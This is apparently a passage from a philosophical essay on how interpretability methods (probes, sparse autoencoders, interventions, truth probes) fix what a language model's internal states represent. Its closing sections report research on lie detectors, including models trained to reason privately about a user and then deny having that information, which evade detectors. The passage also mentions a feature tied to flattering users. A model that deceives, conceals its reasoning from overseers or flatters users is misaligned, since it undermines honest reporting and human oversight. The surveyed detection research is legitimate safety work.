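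A more serious problem is that training only compared words with other words, so patterns in the text seem enough to explain the wiring, without Texas itself. Dretske could reply, as with Warsaw, that the text has these patterns largely because Austin *is* the capital. This is true, but the connection is less direct than in his usual cases, where an animal's success with actual food strengthens the response. If every writer had made the same mistake about Texas, training would have produced equally strong connections to the wrong city.

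### Why the answer is correct

Suppose Texas moves its capital to Houston tonight, and someone runs the same model on the same prompt tomorrow. The model will go through exactly the same steps and print "Austin" again, which will then be wrong. So a complete description of the steps explains why the model prints "Austin" on both days, but not why today's answer is correct. To explain that, we also need to know that the sentence is about Texas and that Austin is the capital of Texas today.

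This shows where the argument that content is idle goes too far. Its fourth premise is plausible if we want to know why the model produced the answer. But we may also want to know why the answer was correct, and the steps alone don't explain that.

For a single answer, it may be enough that the *printed words* are about Texas, whatever the features inside the model represent. In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea gives internal states a role too, arguing that their content explains why a system succeeds when it represents things correctly and fails when it doesn't. The system has to achieve this success in a range of circumstances, for example as a result of learning. On this view, a model gives the right capital for Dallas, Houston and El Paso because its "Texas" features are active for cities that really are in Texas and lead to the city that really is the capital.

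The same theory explains some failures. When Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma for the capital of the state containing Tampa, it printed "Florida". It seems to have identified the state but not gone on to name its capital. If a model answered "Topeka" for Kansas City, Missouri, we would suspect that it had placed the city in Kansas and then correctly named that state's capital.

Burge, Peacocke and others reach a similar view from what psychology has to explain. Seeing how far away a tree is involves a relation to the tree. They argue that a theory that explains this should posit states whose contents also relate them to the world. "The model correctly named the capital of Texas" likewise describes the model's behaviour by its relation to Texas.

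Egan replies that we can explain such a relation without building it into the mechanism's states. We can illustrate her point with a house key. To explain why it opens the door, we have to mention both its shape and the lock's, but the key isn't *about* the lock. Facts about Texas might similarly explain a model's success even if none of its features were about Texas.

The Topeka case suggests why content might still be useful. One step went wrong, and the next step worked properly on the result. We can describe this only by distinguishing what the intermediate state stood for from what was true. A key has no intermediate step that could be wrong in this way. Egan could describe the same facts as a failed correlation and add the content as a gloss, so her disagreement with Shea may be partly about what to call part of the theory. Both can accept that explaining correct answers requires facts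 about Texas.

According to Figdor, Burge and the philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker go further and think that if a science such as psychology makes causal claims about content, we may accept those claims at face value. This would make the problem of idle content much easier, but we would still need to study vehicles. An engineer who accepted that Gemma printed "Austin" because it represented Texas would still have to find out which of the two "Texas" patterns to edit.

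### Steps that depend on particular contents

How much we need to say about Texas also depends on the kind of step. In his 2023 article "Moving Beyond Content-Specific Computation in Artificial Neural Networks", Shea calls a step *content-specific* if it is good only because of the particular things its states represent. The step from "Texas" to "Austin" is content-specific, because it would lead to wrong answers if the first state stood for Ohio. Other steps work equally well whatever their states represent, such as copying "A" from "A & B" or moving a pattern unchanged from one place to another.

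The Dallas question seems to involve both kinds in Gemma. Information about the state moves from the word "Dallas" to the end of the prompt by about layer 25, and an accurate transfer would be just as useful if the city were in Ohio. But the step from the state to its capital depends on which state it is.

A person could answer the question differently, by remembering that Dallas is in Texas and that the capital of Texas is Austin, then combining the two sentences. The final step is valid whatever the names refer to, so we need facts about Texas only to explain why the premises are true. In the network's two-step route, the fact about Austin seems to be built into a connection, so we need that fact to explain why the step itself is good.

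Models can also write such premises down when a user asks them to reason step by step. But the written argument may not be how the model reached its answer. Zahedi and colleagues tried to read Gemma's final answer from its activations before it had written any reasoning. For questions that combine two facts, they succeeded for 39% or 43% of the correct answers, depending on the method. For puzzles about putting objects in order, they succeeded for only 5% or 7%, which was no better than for a plausible wrong answer.

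In the tasks other than the puzzles, which included logical deduction, the answer was readable early in 53% or 63% of cases. This doesn't fit the idea, which the puzzles' interchangeable names might suggest, that the model needs written steps for exactly the reasoning that doesn't depend on particular contents. Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether the early answer affected what the model finally printed. Whether a written argument is valid doesn't depend on how the model produced it.

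### Indicators of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, propose using this kind of evidence to judge what a model understands. They regard understanding as a matter of grasping connections, and distinguish three forms of it:

- *Conceptual understanding* connects different descriptions of one thing, as when a single feature responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures.
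- *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such features in ways that reflect facts, for example that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
- *Principled understanding* replaces many memorised facts with a compact procedure that connects them.

The "Texas" features are evidence of the first form, and their connection to "Austin" is evidence of the second. We can't learn much about the third from this example, because no general principle determines which city is a state's capital.

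Beckmann and Queloz accept that correlation isn't enough to make a feature a representation. Any system that predicts text efficiently will have internal variables that correlate with things in the world. They therefore also require, following Williams and others, that the model exploit the feature in a way that explains its success. As evidence, they cite Claude's reply that it *was* the Golden Gate Bridge when its feature for the bridge was amplified and a user asked about its physical form.

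This shows that the feature affects what the model prints, but an internal duplicate would have given the same reply whatever its feature was about. The reply is also false, so it isn't a clear example of success. The swap from "Texas" to "California" is better evidence on this point, because "Sacramento" would have been correct if Dallas were in California. This suggests that the later steps use the feature in the way that normally produces correct answers.

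Beckmann and Queloz add that these mechanisms operate alongside simpler ones, so we should ask which mechanism produced a given answer as well as whether the model as a whole understands. In Claude, the route through "Texas" and the direct connection from "Dallas" both favoured "Austin". But when the researchers swapped "Texas" for "California", the model printed "Sacramento" even though the prompt still mentioned Dallas, so the direct connection wasn't enough to keep the answer at "Austin".

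## What interpretability methods measure

A person or another language model attaches labels such as "Texas" and "say a capital" to the numbers that a network computes. Researchers have three main methods for deciding which label goes where. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict a labelled property from a model's activations. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that breaks activations down into a long list of features, which somebody then names. An *intervention* changes some activations so researchers can see what changes downstream.

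| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Where a claim about content enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Activations, with a label for each input | A rule that predicts the label from the activations | In the labels, before training starts |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations without labels | Numbered features, few of them active at once | When someone looks at the inputs that activate a feature and names it |
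| Intervention | Activations, and a change to make to them | New probabilities for the model's outputs | When someone describes the change as "Texas to California" and judges whether the new output fits |

In each case, the experimenter bases the label on facts they already know about the world. The clearest example is a small network whose "world" is a board game.

### A network trained on lists of moves

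In Othello, two players take turns placing black or white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in 20 million games. A program had generated the games by picking legal moves at random. Each game was only a list of squares, such as C5 or F4, with nothing about a board, discs, colours or rules.

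After training, the network's top prediction was an illegal Othello move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. It can't have done this by memorising games. When Li and colleagues removed every game that opened with C5 from the training data, about a quarter of all possible games, and trained a new network on the rest, the error rate was still only 0.02%.

To find out whether the network kept track of the board, the researchers trained probes to predict from its activations whether each square was empty, black or white at that point in the game. A linear probe computes a weighted sum of the activations for each of the three options and picks the largest. It was wrong more than 20% of the time in every layer, not much better than the 27% to 29% on an untrained network. A probe with an extra layer of its own had an error rate as low as 1.7% on the trained network, but above 25%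 on the untrained one.

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) raises two doubts about such results. A powerful probe might recover only the list of moves from the activations and compute the board itself. Or the network might represent the board while the probe relies on other information that the network never uses. The first doubt is less serious because the untrained network's activations also preserve some information about the moves, yet the probe could recover little of the board from them.

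Li and colleagues answered the second doubt by adjusting the network's activations partway through a game. They changed them until the probe's output for one square switched to a different colour, then let the network finish its computation. If the altered board had, say, eight legal moves, they compared these with the network's eight most probable moves and counted every wrong or missing one. Measured against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the adjustment and 0.12 with it.

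In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game could produce, and the average number of errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This seems to me the most telling result, because the altered activations can't have worked by representing a different legal sequence of moves.

### Mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the same network with different labels. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. A linear probe was 99.6% accurate with these labels, compared with 75% for black and white.

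The XOR pattern, in which exactly one of two things is true, explains the difference. Black moves on odd turns, so a disc is white when exactly one of "this disc is mine" and "this is an odd turn" is true. No weighted sum of those two facts can identify the white discs, but a probe with an extra layer can compute XOR. The doubt about complex probes was therefore partly right, since Li and colleagues' successful probe had apparently computed the colours from information that the network stored in another form.

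Nanda and colleagues also found a simpler way to change the network's moves, which was to add the direction for "mine" to its activations. This turned an opponent's disc into the player's own and left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 without the change. Adding the direction for "empty" removed a disc from the board and left an average of 0.02. They warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, because black and white had seemed the obvious categories to people looking at a board.

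They also found that the network does more than track the board. From about the thirtieth move, the right moves could often be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could, which suggests that the network has a simpler way to find moves in the endgame. But interventions on the board still worked there, with 0.11 errors against 1.99.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Mistral and LLaMA-2. They matched activations to the board with up to 99% accuracy, without labelled examples, and found that the models had learned very similar board features.

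### Which squares the states are about

These experiments are strong evidence that Othello-GPT's activations track the state of each square and that the network uses them to choose moves, but they don't show which square each activation pattern represents. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees leaves the starting position unchanged but swaps C5 with F4 and D6 with E3. Reflecting the board in either long diagonal also leaves the starting position unchanged. We could reinterpret all the moves in any of these three ways, and every game in the training data would still be legal. If we relabelled the squares to match, every probe and intervention would give exactly the same numbers. So the state that Li and colleagues would assign to C5 fits F4 equally well.

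The colours have the same problem. A list of moves doesn't show that Black goes first, or that the discs have colours at all. Li and colleagues knew the rules and built them into the labels. The labels "mine" and "yours" assume less, which is another reason to favour them, besides the linear fit.

An internalist can reply that an Othello board turned upside down is still an Othello board. On this view, the states represent positions in an abstract game, and C5 and F4 differ in that game only in name. I think this is a good answer, because arguments from the environment are weakest for numbers, as we saw earlier, and Othello positions are abstract in a similar way. But most of what people hope to find represented in a language model isn't.

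### A map of the world

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. The correct coordinates came from DBpedia, a database built from Wikipedia. They trained similar probes for places in the United States and in New York City, and for three kinds of dates.

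They measured success with *R*², the share of the variation in the labels that the predictions account for, where 1 is perfect. The figures below are for the largest model, on names they kept out of the probe's training data.

| What the probe predicted | *R*² |
|---|---|
| Location of places around the world | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 0.359 |
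| Year a historical figure died | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 0.885 |
| Date of *New York Times* headlines | 0.746 |

Gurnee and Tegmark point out a rival explanation, which is that the model may have one feature for being in France, another for being in Peru, and so on, but no information about where these countries are. A probe could learn the coordinates of each country's centre from the labels and assign them to every town in that country. The model would then represent only which country a place is in, and the probe would supply the country's location.

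To test this, the researchers left out all the places in one country, trained a probe on the rest, and then tested it on the missing country. For each missing place, they measured the percentage of other places that the probe put closer to the correct location than it put the place itself. Guessing would give 50%. The figure was 7.1% when the training data included the country and 16.4% when it didn't, which is worse but still much better than guessing. For New York, leaving out a borough raised the figure from 26.2% to 43.3%, close to guessing. For historical figures, leaving out a century made little difference (11.5% and 11.9%).

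The probe tended to put a country left out of its training data in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark take this as weak evidence that the model has learned its own coordinates, while the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude. They can't rule out that the model instead represents which larger or overlapping regions a place belongs to.

That conversion depends on the actual Earth. Imagine a planet that is a mirror image of ours, where people write exactly the same texts because they have also swapped words such as "east" and "west" or "left" and "right". A network trained there could be identical to Llama. If we recorded that planet's longitudes in our own terms, every label would change sign. The probe's longitude weights would change sign too, and *R*² would stay the same. A probe can fit either planet equally well, so its success doesn't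 show which planet the activations are about.

The model's coordinates might instead reflect only how people use city names, such as which cities they mention together. Williams suggested a similar explanation for colour words.

Later studies, cited by Costa and Tolooshams (2026) in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, also found that language models represent the days of the week and the months of the year in circles. Researchers have also become more careful about what a successful probe shows. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, point to language models that encode grammatical information their task doesn't require, and to evidence that a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to how much the model depends on the information. Gurnee and Tegmark had made the same caveat, so they also looked for individual "space neurons"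 and intervened on them. The copy of "Texas" at the end of Gemma's prompt is a recent example of information that could be read but made little difference to the answer.

### Naming autoencoder features

Probes can find only what researchers thought to label. Sparse autoencoders don't have this limitation, because no labels go in. A typical one turns a list of activations *x* into a much longer list *z*, and then uses *z* to build an approximation *x̂* of the original:

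*z* = σ(*W*ᵀ*x* + *b*),  *x̂* = *Dz*

Training adjusts *W*, *b* and *D* so that *x̂* is close to *x*. The function σ sets most entries of *z* to zero, so the autoencoder has to rebuild each *x* from a few entries. Each column of *D* is a direction in activation space, and the matching entry of *z* shows how active that direction is. This procedure is defined without reference to bridges or states.

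An autoencoder produces a numbered list of directions. The one behind the Golden Gate Bridge feature had 34 million, of which about 100 were active at a time. According to Chalmers, just under half seemed interpretable, though Claude itself did the interpreting. To name a feature, someone collects the texts and pictures that activate it and describes what they have in common. The description of the Golden Gate Bridge feature is a claim about the bridge only because the texts and pictures, and the words used to describe them, are already about the bridge.

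Using a language model to write the labels doesn't avoid this problem. If engineers in East and West had their own language models name the feature for Odile Marsh, both would print "Odile Marsh", and we would still have to work out which woman each label refers to. Tests of labels don't help either, because Arora and colleagues' label "Texas" would have scored just as well on the distant planet where the name belongs to another place.

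Labels can also leave a feature's role unclear. Researchers labeled one feature in Claude "sycophancy" because it is active when the model flatters its users. Chalmers notes that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature might represent flattery, or it might just be part of what makes the model flatter people, as adrenaline is part of being frightened without representing fear. We can't tell which from a list of the inputs that activate the feature.

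### What an edit changes

Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) gave the model GPT-J the words "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it normally continues with "Paris". They corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower" until the model no longer produced "Paris", then restored the original activations in one place at a time to see where this brought "Paris" back. Apart from the last step before the output, restoring one of the middle layers had the largest effect. They then altered that layer to make "Rome" a more likely continuation than "Paris". The edited model also generated advice to fly to Rome to see the tower.

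Meng and colleagues edited a model to say that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Chalmers reports that when later researchers gave an edited model the words "Rome has a tower called", it didn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit might therefore be better described as changing what the model prints when a text names the tower first than as replacing a belief that the tower is in Paris with a belief that it is in Rome. Researchers can test which description is right because the two predict different outputs. The same kind of test can't show whether the model represents the tower in Paris or a matching tower on another planet, because the outputs would be the same in both cases.

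Interventions also leave some doubt about what a component does. Hu and colleagues distinguish showing that a component matters from showing what its job is. When researchers disable part of a language model, later parts sometimes compensate, so the measured effect depends on those parts too. Neuroscientists had the same difficulty with zebra finches. Briefly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted a finch's song, but the bird recovered its song after they permanently destroyed the region. The sudden silencing had disrupted other circuits too, so it exaggerated what the region contributed.

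### Harding's three conditions

In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three conditions for calling a pattern of activations a representation of some property. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses all three:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
- *Use*: the model uses that information to perform its task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern can get the property wrong.

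Probes test the information condition, which is whether a pattern in the model carries information about a property. But a pattern that carries information about one property also carries information about anything that correlates with it, which is the disjunction problem again. In Othello-GPT, the same pattern carries information about the disc on a square and about the number that the game-generating program stored for that square.

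Interventions test the condition about use and can rule out some rival interpretations, as those with unreachable boards did. They can't distinguish two properties that would make the same difference to everything the model does. The condition about use also makes representation relative to a task. *Representation in large language models* accepts this for Harding's practical purposes but holds that a general theory should avoid it. People outside the network usually determine what its task is, as we saw with Warsaw.

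The third condition needs a standard of correctness. Late in an Othello game, probes read the board less accurately, and Nanda and colleagues can't tell whether the network is failing to work out the board or no longer needs all of it. Only the first would be misrepresentation. One could investigate this with a second version of Othello-GPT, which Li and colleagues trained on championship games. Its top move was illegal 5.17% of the time. If the illegal moves would be legal on the board that the probe reads, the network probably had the wrong board and chose its move correctly from it. If the probe reads the right board, the mistake came later. *Use and usability* (2026) calls this last kind of failure *misuse*, in which a state contains the right information but the rest of the system handles it badly.

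Both diagnoses assume that the state is about the board that results from this list of moves. If it were about some other board, an apparent error might not be an error. This supports Chalmers's view that the third condition is more a test that any theory of content should pass than a rule for working out content. *Representation in large language models* leaves the condition out for another reason. It argues that a list of signs that something is a representation doesn't need the condition, because a misrepresentation explains a failure only together with other facts about the system. I would keep it as a guide to experiments, since tracing a wrong answer to a wrong intermediate state is among the best evidence that the state represented something.

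### More than one way to divide a network

Researchers often don't know which vehicle they are studying, though we have assumed so far that they do. Williams and colleagues describe *feature splitting*, in which an autoencoder finds more or fewer features depending on the experimenter's choices. One autoencoder might find a single feature for Texas where another finds separate features for its cities and its laws, and researchers have no principled way to decide which is right.

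Even chance affects the results. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data learn different features, and Costa and Tolooshams cite further studies in which repeated runs gave different results. The disagreement may be less serious than it looks, because Hu and colleagues report a 2026 finding that individual features vary from run to run while the subspaces they occupy are reproducible. Similarly, two surveyors can describe the same field using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west.

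A more general problem is how freely researchers may match activations with labels. Suppose that different lists of moves always produce different activations in Othello-GPT. The activations then determine the list and anything that can be calculated from it, including the Othello board, the number of moves in column C, and the board in a game with quite different rules. Some mathematical function can calculate each of these perfectly from the activations, even in an untrained network. Li and colleagues could distinguish the trained network from the untrained one only because their probe was too limited to compute every such function.

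In 2025, Denis Sutter and colleagues showed that interventions can match a network to almost any algorithm if researchers allow any mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. This resembles Newman's objection to Russell that any collection of things has any structure we like if we can choose the relations freely.

The usual solution is to allow only simple mappings, especially linear ones, because the later layers of a network also begin by taking weighted sums and so can easily use what a linear probe can read. But this restriction might exclude the mapping that correctly describes what the network represents. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) lists assumptions that researchers commonly make, such as that a concept is a single direction which stays the same in every context, and warns that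 methods work less well where these are false. Nanda and colleagues add that whether a representation counts as linear depends on how we label what it represents. If a network that calculates gravity contains a neuron whose value is the square of the distance between two objects, we can say that the neuron represents distance non-linearly or that it represents squared distance linearly. The second description is at least as natural, because the law of gravity uses squared distance.

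All these results concern which vehicles a network has, which is a separate question from what those vehicles are about. Even if every autoencoder found the same features, we would still need to know whether "Odile Marsh" was about the woman in East or the one in West. Two research teams could also disagree about whether Llama has one vehicle for Texas or three, yet agree that any such vehicle is about Texas. Further study of the network can help identify its vehicles, but if externalists are right, we also need facts about the network's surroundings to determine what they are about.

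In practice, judgements about content can affect which internal states researchers identify as vehicles. Nanda and colleagues found a simpler vehicle by trying a different content, and researchers choose vehicles partly by content when they prefer autoencoders whose features are easy to name.

### Whether this matters in practice

Williams and colleagues doubt that a network has one true division into features. Biologists study ecosystems, organs and cells without asking which is the real level, and on this view interpretability researchers should likewise choose whichever division best helps them predict and control a model. *The Concept of Representation in ML* similarly accepts that, until recently, engineers could mostly manage with a working notion of representation that doesn't explain what fixes content. But it objects to larger claims, such as the Platonic hypothesis.

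Chalmers thinks externalism is a manageable difficulty. Interpreters can include facts about the environment when they have them. When they don't, they can use narrower descriptions, like the one we considered for "water", and lose little explanatory power.

I find these replies convincing for a model that stays in the surroundings where researchers labelled its states. Nanda and colleagues can steer Othello-GPT with the direction for "mine" without considering upside-down boards. An engineer who turns down a feature labelled "sycophancy" only needs the model to flatter people less. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) discuss editing, steering and monitoring models to make them safer, and much of this work depends on whether a change has the intended effect.

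A probe can stop detecting what its label describes when the model or its surroundings change. Suppose one of our two hospitals trains a probe to detect messages about its own Dr Novak and forward them to her. If the other hospital installs the same model and probe, the activations will be the same, and the probe will forward messages about the wrong doctor, even though its score on the original test data will still be excellent. A probe trained on sentences labelled true or false can go out of date in a similar way. Barez and colleagues say that researchers still need to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. One way is to write down the assumptions that a label depends on.

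### One claim written out in full

Here is what such a record could look like for a single feature of Othello-GPT.

| Part of the claim | Details |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | The direction that Nanda and colleagues' linear probe learned for "mine" at square C4, in the layer where the probe did best |
| Evidence of information | The probe is 99.6% accurate in that layer, averaged over all squares |
| Evidence of use | Adding directions of this kind to the activations reduces the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10 |
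| Rival contents tested | "The disc on C4 is black", which a linear probe reads much less accurately; "a different legal game came before this", which doesn't fit the interventions that produced unreachable boards |
| Rival contents not excluded | The same claim about F5, which is where C4 ends up if we turn the board upside down; the same claim about another game with matching rules |
| Environment assumed | "C4" in the training data stands for square C4 of an Othello board, as it did in the program that generated the games |

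Given that assumption, the direction represents that the disc on C4 belongs to the player about to move. The case against interpreting it as "black" also assumes that the network stores such facts as directions, since a more flexible probe could read the colours too. Further experiments on the network could test this second assumption, but they could not establish whether the disc is on C4 or F5. We know that only from how the program used the names of the squares.

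## Reading a model's beliefs and goals from the inside

The probe for C4 reads one fact about one square, whereas Chalmers wants to list everything a model believes and everything it is trying to bring about. He calls this programme *propositional interpretability* because it deals with *propositional attitudes*, which are states such as beliefs and goals that concern something that may or may not be the case.

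A list of active features isn't enough to identify a model's beliefs and goals. If the features for "kill" and "humans" are both active, the model may be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even the full sentence doesn't show whether the model holds it as a belief or as a goal. That difference matters a great deal if, for example, a lending model represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some group.

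### A log of thoughts

Chalmers challenges researchers to build a *thought logger*, which would take in the computational facts about a model, plus any relevant facts about its environment, and print the model's attitudes as they arise. His sample log, from a game of chess, lists the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that moving the queen to f8 will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. No log could be complete, because anyone who believes that it's raining arguably also believes that it's raining or snowing, that it's raining or Tuesday, and so on without end. Chalmers would therefore accept a log of only the active judgements, or only the most important attitudes.

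Researchers already have some of the parts for a log of a model's beliefs and goals. In work from 2024 that Chalmers describes, Feng and colleagues trained one probe to find names in a model's activations and another to find countries. A third probe identified the country the model had tied to each name, producing statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". But the researchers had chosen the relation in advance, so a log built this way can contain only what they thought to look for. A model's written reasoning, or *chain of thought*, doesn't have this limit and already comes in sentences, but it often misdescribes the processing behind an answer and leaves much of it out.

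Chalmers draws on Lewis's question about Karl for the format of an entry. Lewis suggested recording that Karl believes or desires, to some degree and at some time, the proposition that a certain sentence expresses in a certain context. If externalists are right, "Odile Marsh grew up in a lighthouse" expresses one proposition in East and another in West, so an entry that gives the sentence without its context doesn't specify what the model believes.

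### Three remedies and their costs

Chalmers accepts that externalism makes his programme harder, and he suggests three ways to cope.

The most direct approach is to give the interpreter facts about the environment as well as the network. Chalmers admits it isn't obvious in advance how to specify those facts, and that some of them may be unknown. Any mistakes people make about the model's surroundings also carry over into the log.

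Another option is to log only narrow content, which internal duplicates share. Chalmers thinks this may be enough for many purposes, and it should be enough to predict what a model will print next. But the entry about Odile Marsh would be the same in East and West. Nobody could tell from it whether the belief is true, or which woman would receive a letter if the model decided to send her one. Finding words narrow enough to write the entry in is also a long-standing difficulty.

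The third is the compromise described earlier, which uses environmental facts where they are available and descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" where they aren't. Somebody has to choose the description, though, and several may fit equally well until an unusual case arises. "The woman who wrote these novels" and "the woman people here call Odile Marsh" refer to the same person unless Marsh used a ghostwriter. If she did, the choice of description determines which woman the model's beliefs are about. Further experiments might show which description the model's processing follows, but only if somebody has thought to test the ghostwriter case.

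### Looking for what a model takes to be true

The attitude that researchers have studied most is belief, and their usual method is to look for a difference between activations on true sentences and on false ones. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues tried to do this without labels. They wrote each question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no", and trained a probe *p* on the two activations *x*⁺ and *x*⁻ to make this sum small:

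[*p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻))]² + min(*p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻))²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is small when one of them is close to 0. A confident, consistent believer would satisfy both conditions.

Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the word "banana", can also give the probe a perfect score. Let *p*(*x*⁺) be 1 if the question has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and let *p*(*x*⁻) be the reverse. One value is then always 1 and the other 0, so both terms vanish, even if the property has no connection to truth. In their experiments, when they added a random word to each text, the method tended to find the word. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice, it tended to find her opinion.

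Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reached a similar conclusion in the same year. They found that probes trained on labelled statements could fail on simple negations of those statements. They also argued that a probe that did generalise might be detecting another property that correlates with truth, such as being widely believed. They concluded only that nobody had yet shown how to read a language model's beliefs, leaving open whether it has any.

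### When only five sentences count

To see why this problem is easy to miss, imagine a test with 100 sentences. "True" and "widely asserted" agree on 95 of them.

| Kind of sentence | Number | Example | Reading if the probe tracks truth | Reading if it tracks wide assertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and widely asserted | 48 | Paris is in France | True | True |
| False and not widely asserted | 47 | Paris is in Peru | False | False |
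| False but widely asserted | 3 | People use only a tenth of their brains | False | True |
| True but seldom asserted | 2 | 4,871 × 3 = 14,613 | True | False |

A probe that tracks only wide assertion and a probe that tracks truth but misses five of the easy sentences both score 95%. On the last five sentences, however, the first probe gets everything wrong and the second gets everything right. Five is a small sample, since random guessing would get all of them wrong once in 32 tries on average. A researcher who wants a better test should therefore look for more sentences like those about brains, where truth and wide assertion differ, and use fewer like those about Paris, where they agree.

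Somebody still has to know that the claim about brains is false. If the people who label the sentences share a popular error, they will put it in the top row. A probe for *belief* also shouldn't always agree with the truth. If the model itself accepts the claim about brains, the probe should classify that sentence as "true".

### Newer truth and lie probes

Recent studies have built much harsher tests. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) introduces sets of questions in which truth always conflicts with some other property. In one set, earlier examples in the prompt reward wrong answers, which makes the false answer more probable. In another, the model plays a character who privately believes something false. In a third, the prompt asks for an answer in square brackets, but the true answer to a question such as "What is 7 + 6?" is in round brackets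 and the false one is in square brackets.

Their main test uses 15 personas, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. The researchers placed both a true and a false answer after the same persona prompt, so a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising the persona. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. Each score is the chance that the probe ranks a random true answer above a random false one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 0 means the probe ranks every false answer above every true one.

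| What the probe learned from | Personas | Truth against probability | Truth against the character's belief | Truth against the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain true and false statements, given as the assistant's reply | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| The model's answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Pairs of honest and dishonest replies | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
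| Plain statements, plus questions whose prompt demands the wrong answer | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The scores in the last column suggest that the first three probes were largely detecting whether the model had followed instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues designed the probe in the bottom row, and they say its perfect scores are unsurprising because they chose its training data to separate truth from these properties. They also expect further confusions to turn up. On a newer model, Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was almost perfect on the three special sets but scored only 0.171 on the personas, and nobody has identified the property responsible.

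Other work separates truth from what people expect or believe. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on any one of five kinds of truth also work on the other four, but they do poorly when a model lies to please the user or when the honest answer differs from the one the user expects. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined falsehoods that people of a past era believed. The direction that separates these from falsehoods nobody believed is almost at right angles to the truth direction, which is some evidence that a truth probe isn't just detecting how widely a claim was believed. The paper still warns that such probes may track coherence or probability instead of belief.

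*Social Priors* (2026) reports the most revealing result for externalists. Researchers fitted a truth direction once, on statements about cities and Spanish translations, in an unmodified copy of the model Qwen3-32B. They then applied it to copies trained further on texts describing one of four different worlds. Negating a claim lowered the reading when the claim was about the world the copy had learned about, and raised it when the claim was about one of the other three. This held in all 12 cases they could test. The copies accepted rival accounts, so the direction can't have been tracking which account was correct. It seems to track what each copy accepts, but it could also be tracking what the copy's training texts asserted, because each copy accepted the world that its own texts widely asserted.

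Better test sentences could probably distinguish those two readings, but they couldn't distinguish East from West. A truth probe would give the same result for the lighthouse sentence in both, although the sentence is true in only one.

### Honesty and truth

Distinguishing what a model accepts from what is true gives four cases. In each, an agent exploring a computer network prints "This network is a simulation."

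| | The assertion matches the world | The assertion doesn't match the world |
|---|---|---|
| **It matches the model's internal state** | Honest and correct: the agent takes the network to be a simulation, and it is one | Honest mistake: the agent takes it to be a simulation, but it is real |
| **It doesn't match the model's internal state** | Insincere but correct: the agent takes it to be real, but it is a simulation | Insincere and false: the agent takes it to be real, and it is |

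Reading the agent's activations can help us choose the row, but to choose the column we need to know about the network. If the agent is usually right about such things, its internal state is also indirect evidence about the network, just as a good witness's sincere belief is evidence about a crime. But to rely on that evidence, someone must have checked the agent's record against the facts.

Externalism causes less trouble here than one might expect. We can often tell that an agent's sentence matches its internal state without knowing which network either is about, because the same surroundings determine what both are about. If moving the agent changed which network its sentence was about, its belief would presumably change in the same way.

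Most test data contains only two of the four cases. Von Klinski and colleagues kept only questions that the default assistant answers correctly, so every answer that matched its belief was true and every answer that contradicted it was false. Their probe's excellent scores therefore don't show whether it detects that an answer contradicts the model's belief or that the answer is false. Researchers also disagree about whether a true statement that the speaker believes to be false (the bottom left case) is a lie. Under a definition that von Klinski and colleagues quote, any statement the speaker believes to be false is a lie. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, also require the statement to *be* false.

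Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute tested lie detectors on models that researchers had trained to hide something. One such model reasons privately that the user is female and chooses French word endings accordingly, but says it has no information about the user's gender. On ordinary prompted lies, three detectors that used activations or output probabilities had a median accuracy of 81% to 85%, with lies and honest answers weighted equally. On the specially trained models, this fell to between 50% and 65%, where guessing gives 50%. A language model that read the private reasoning reached 82%, but the researchers had selected the models for having readable reasoning.

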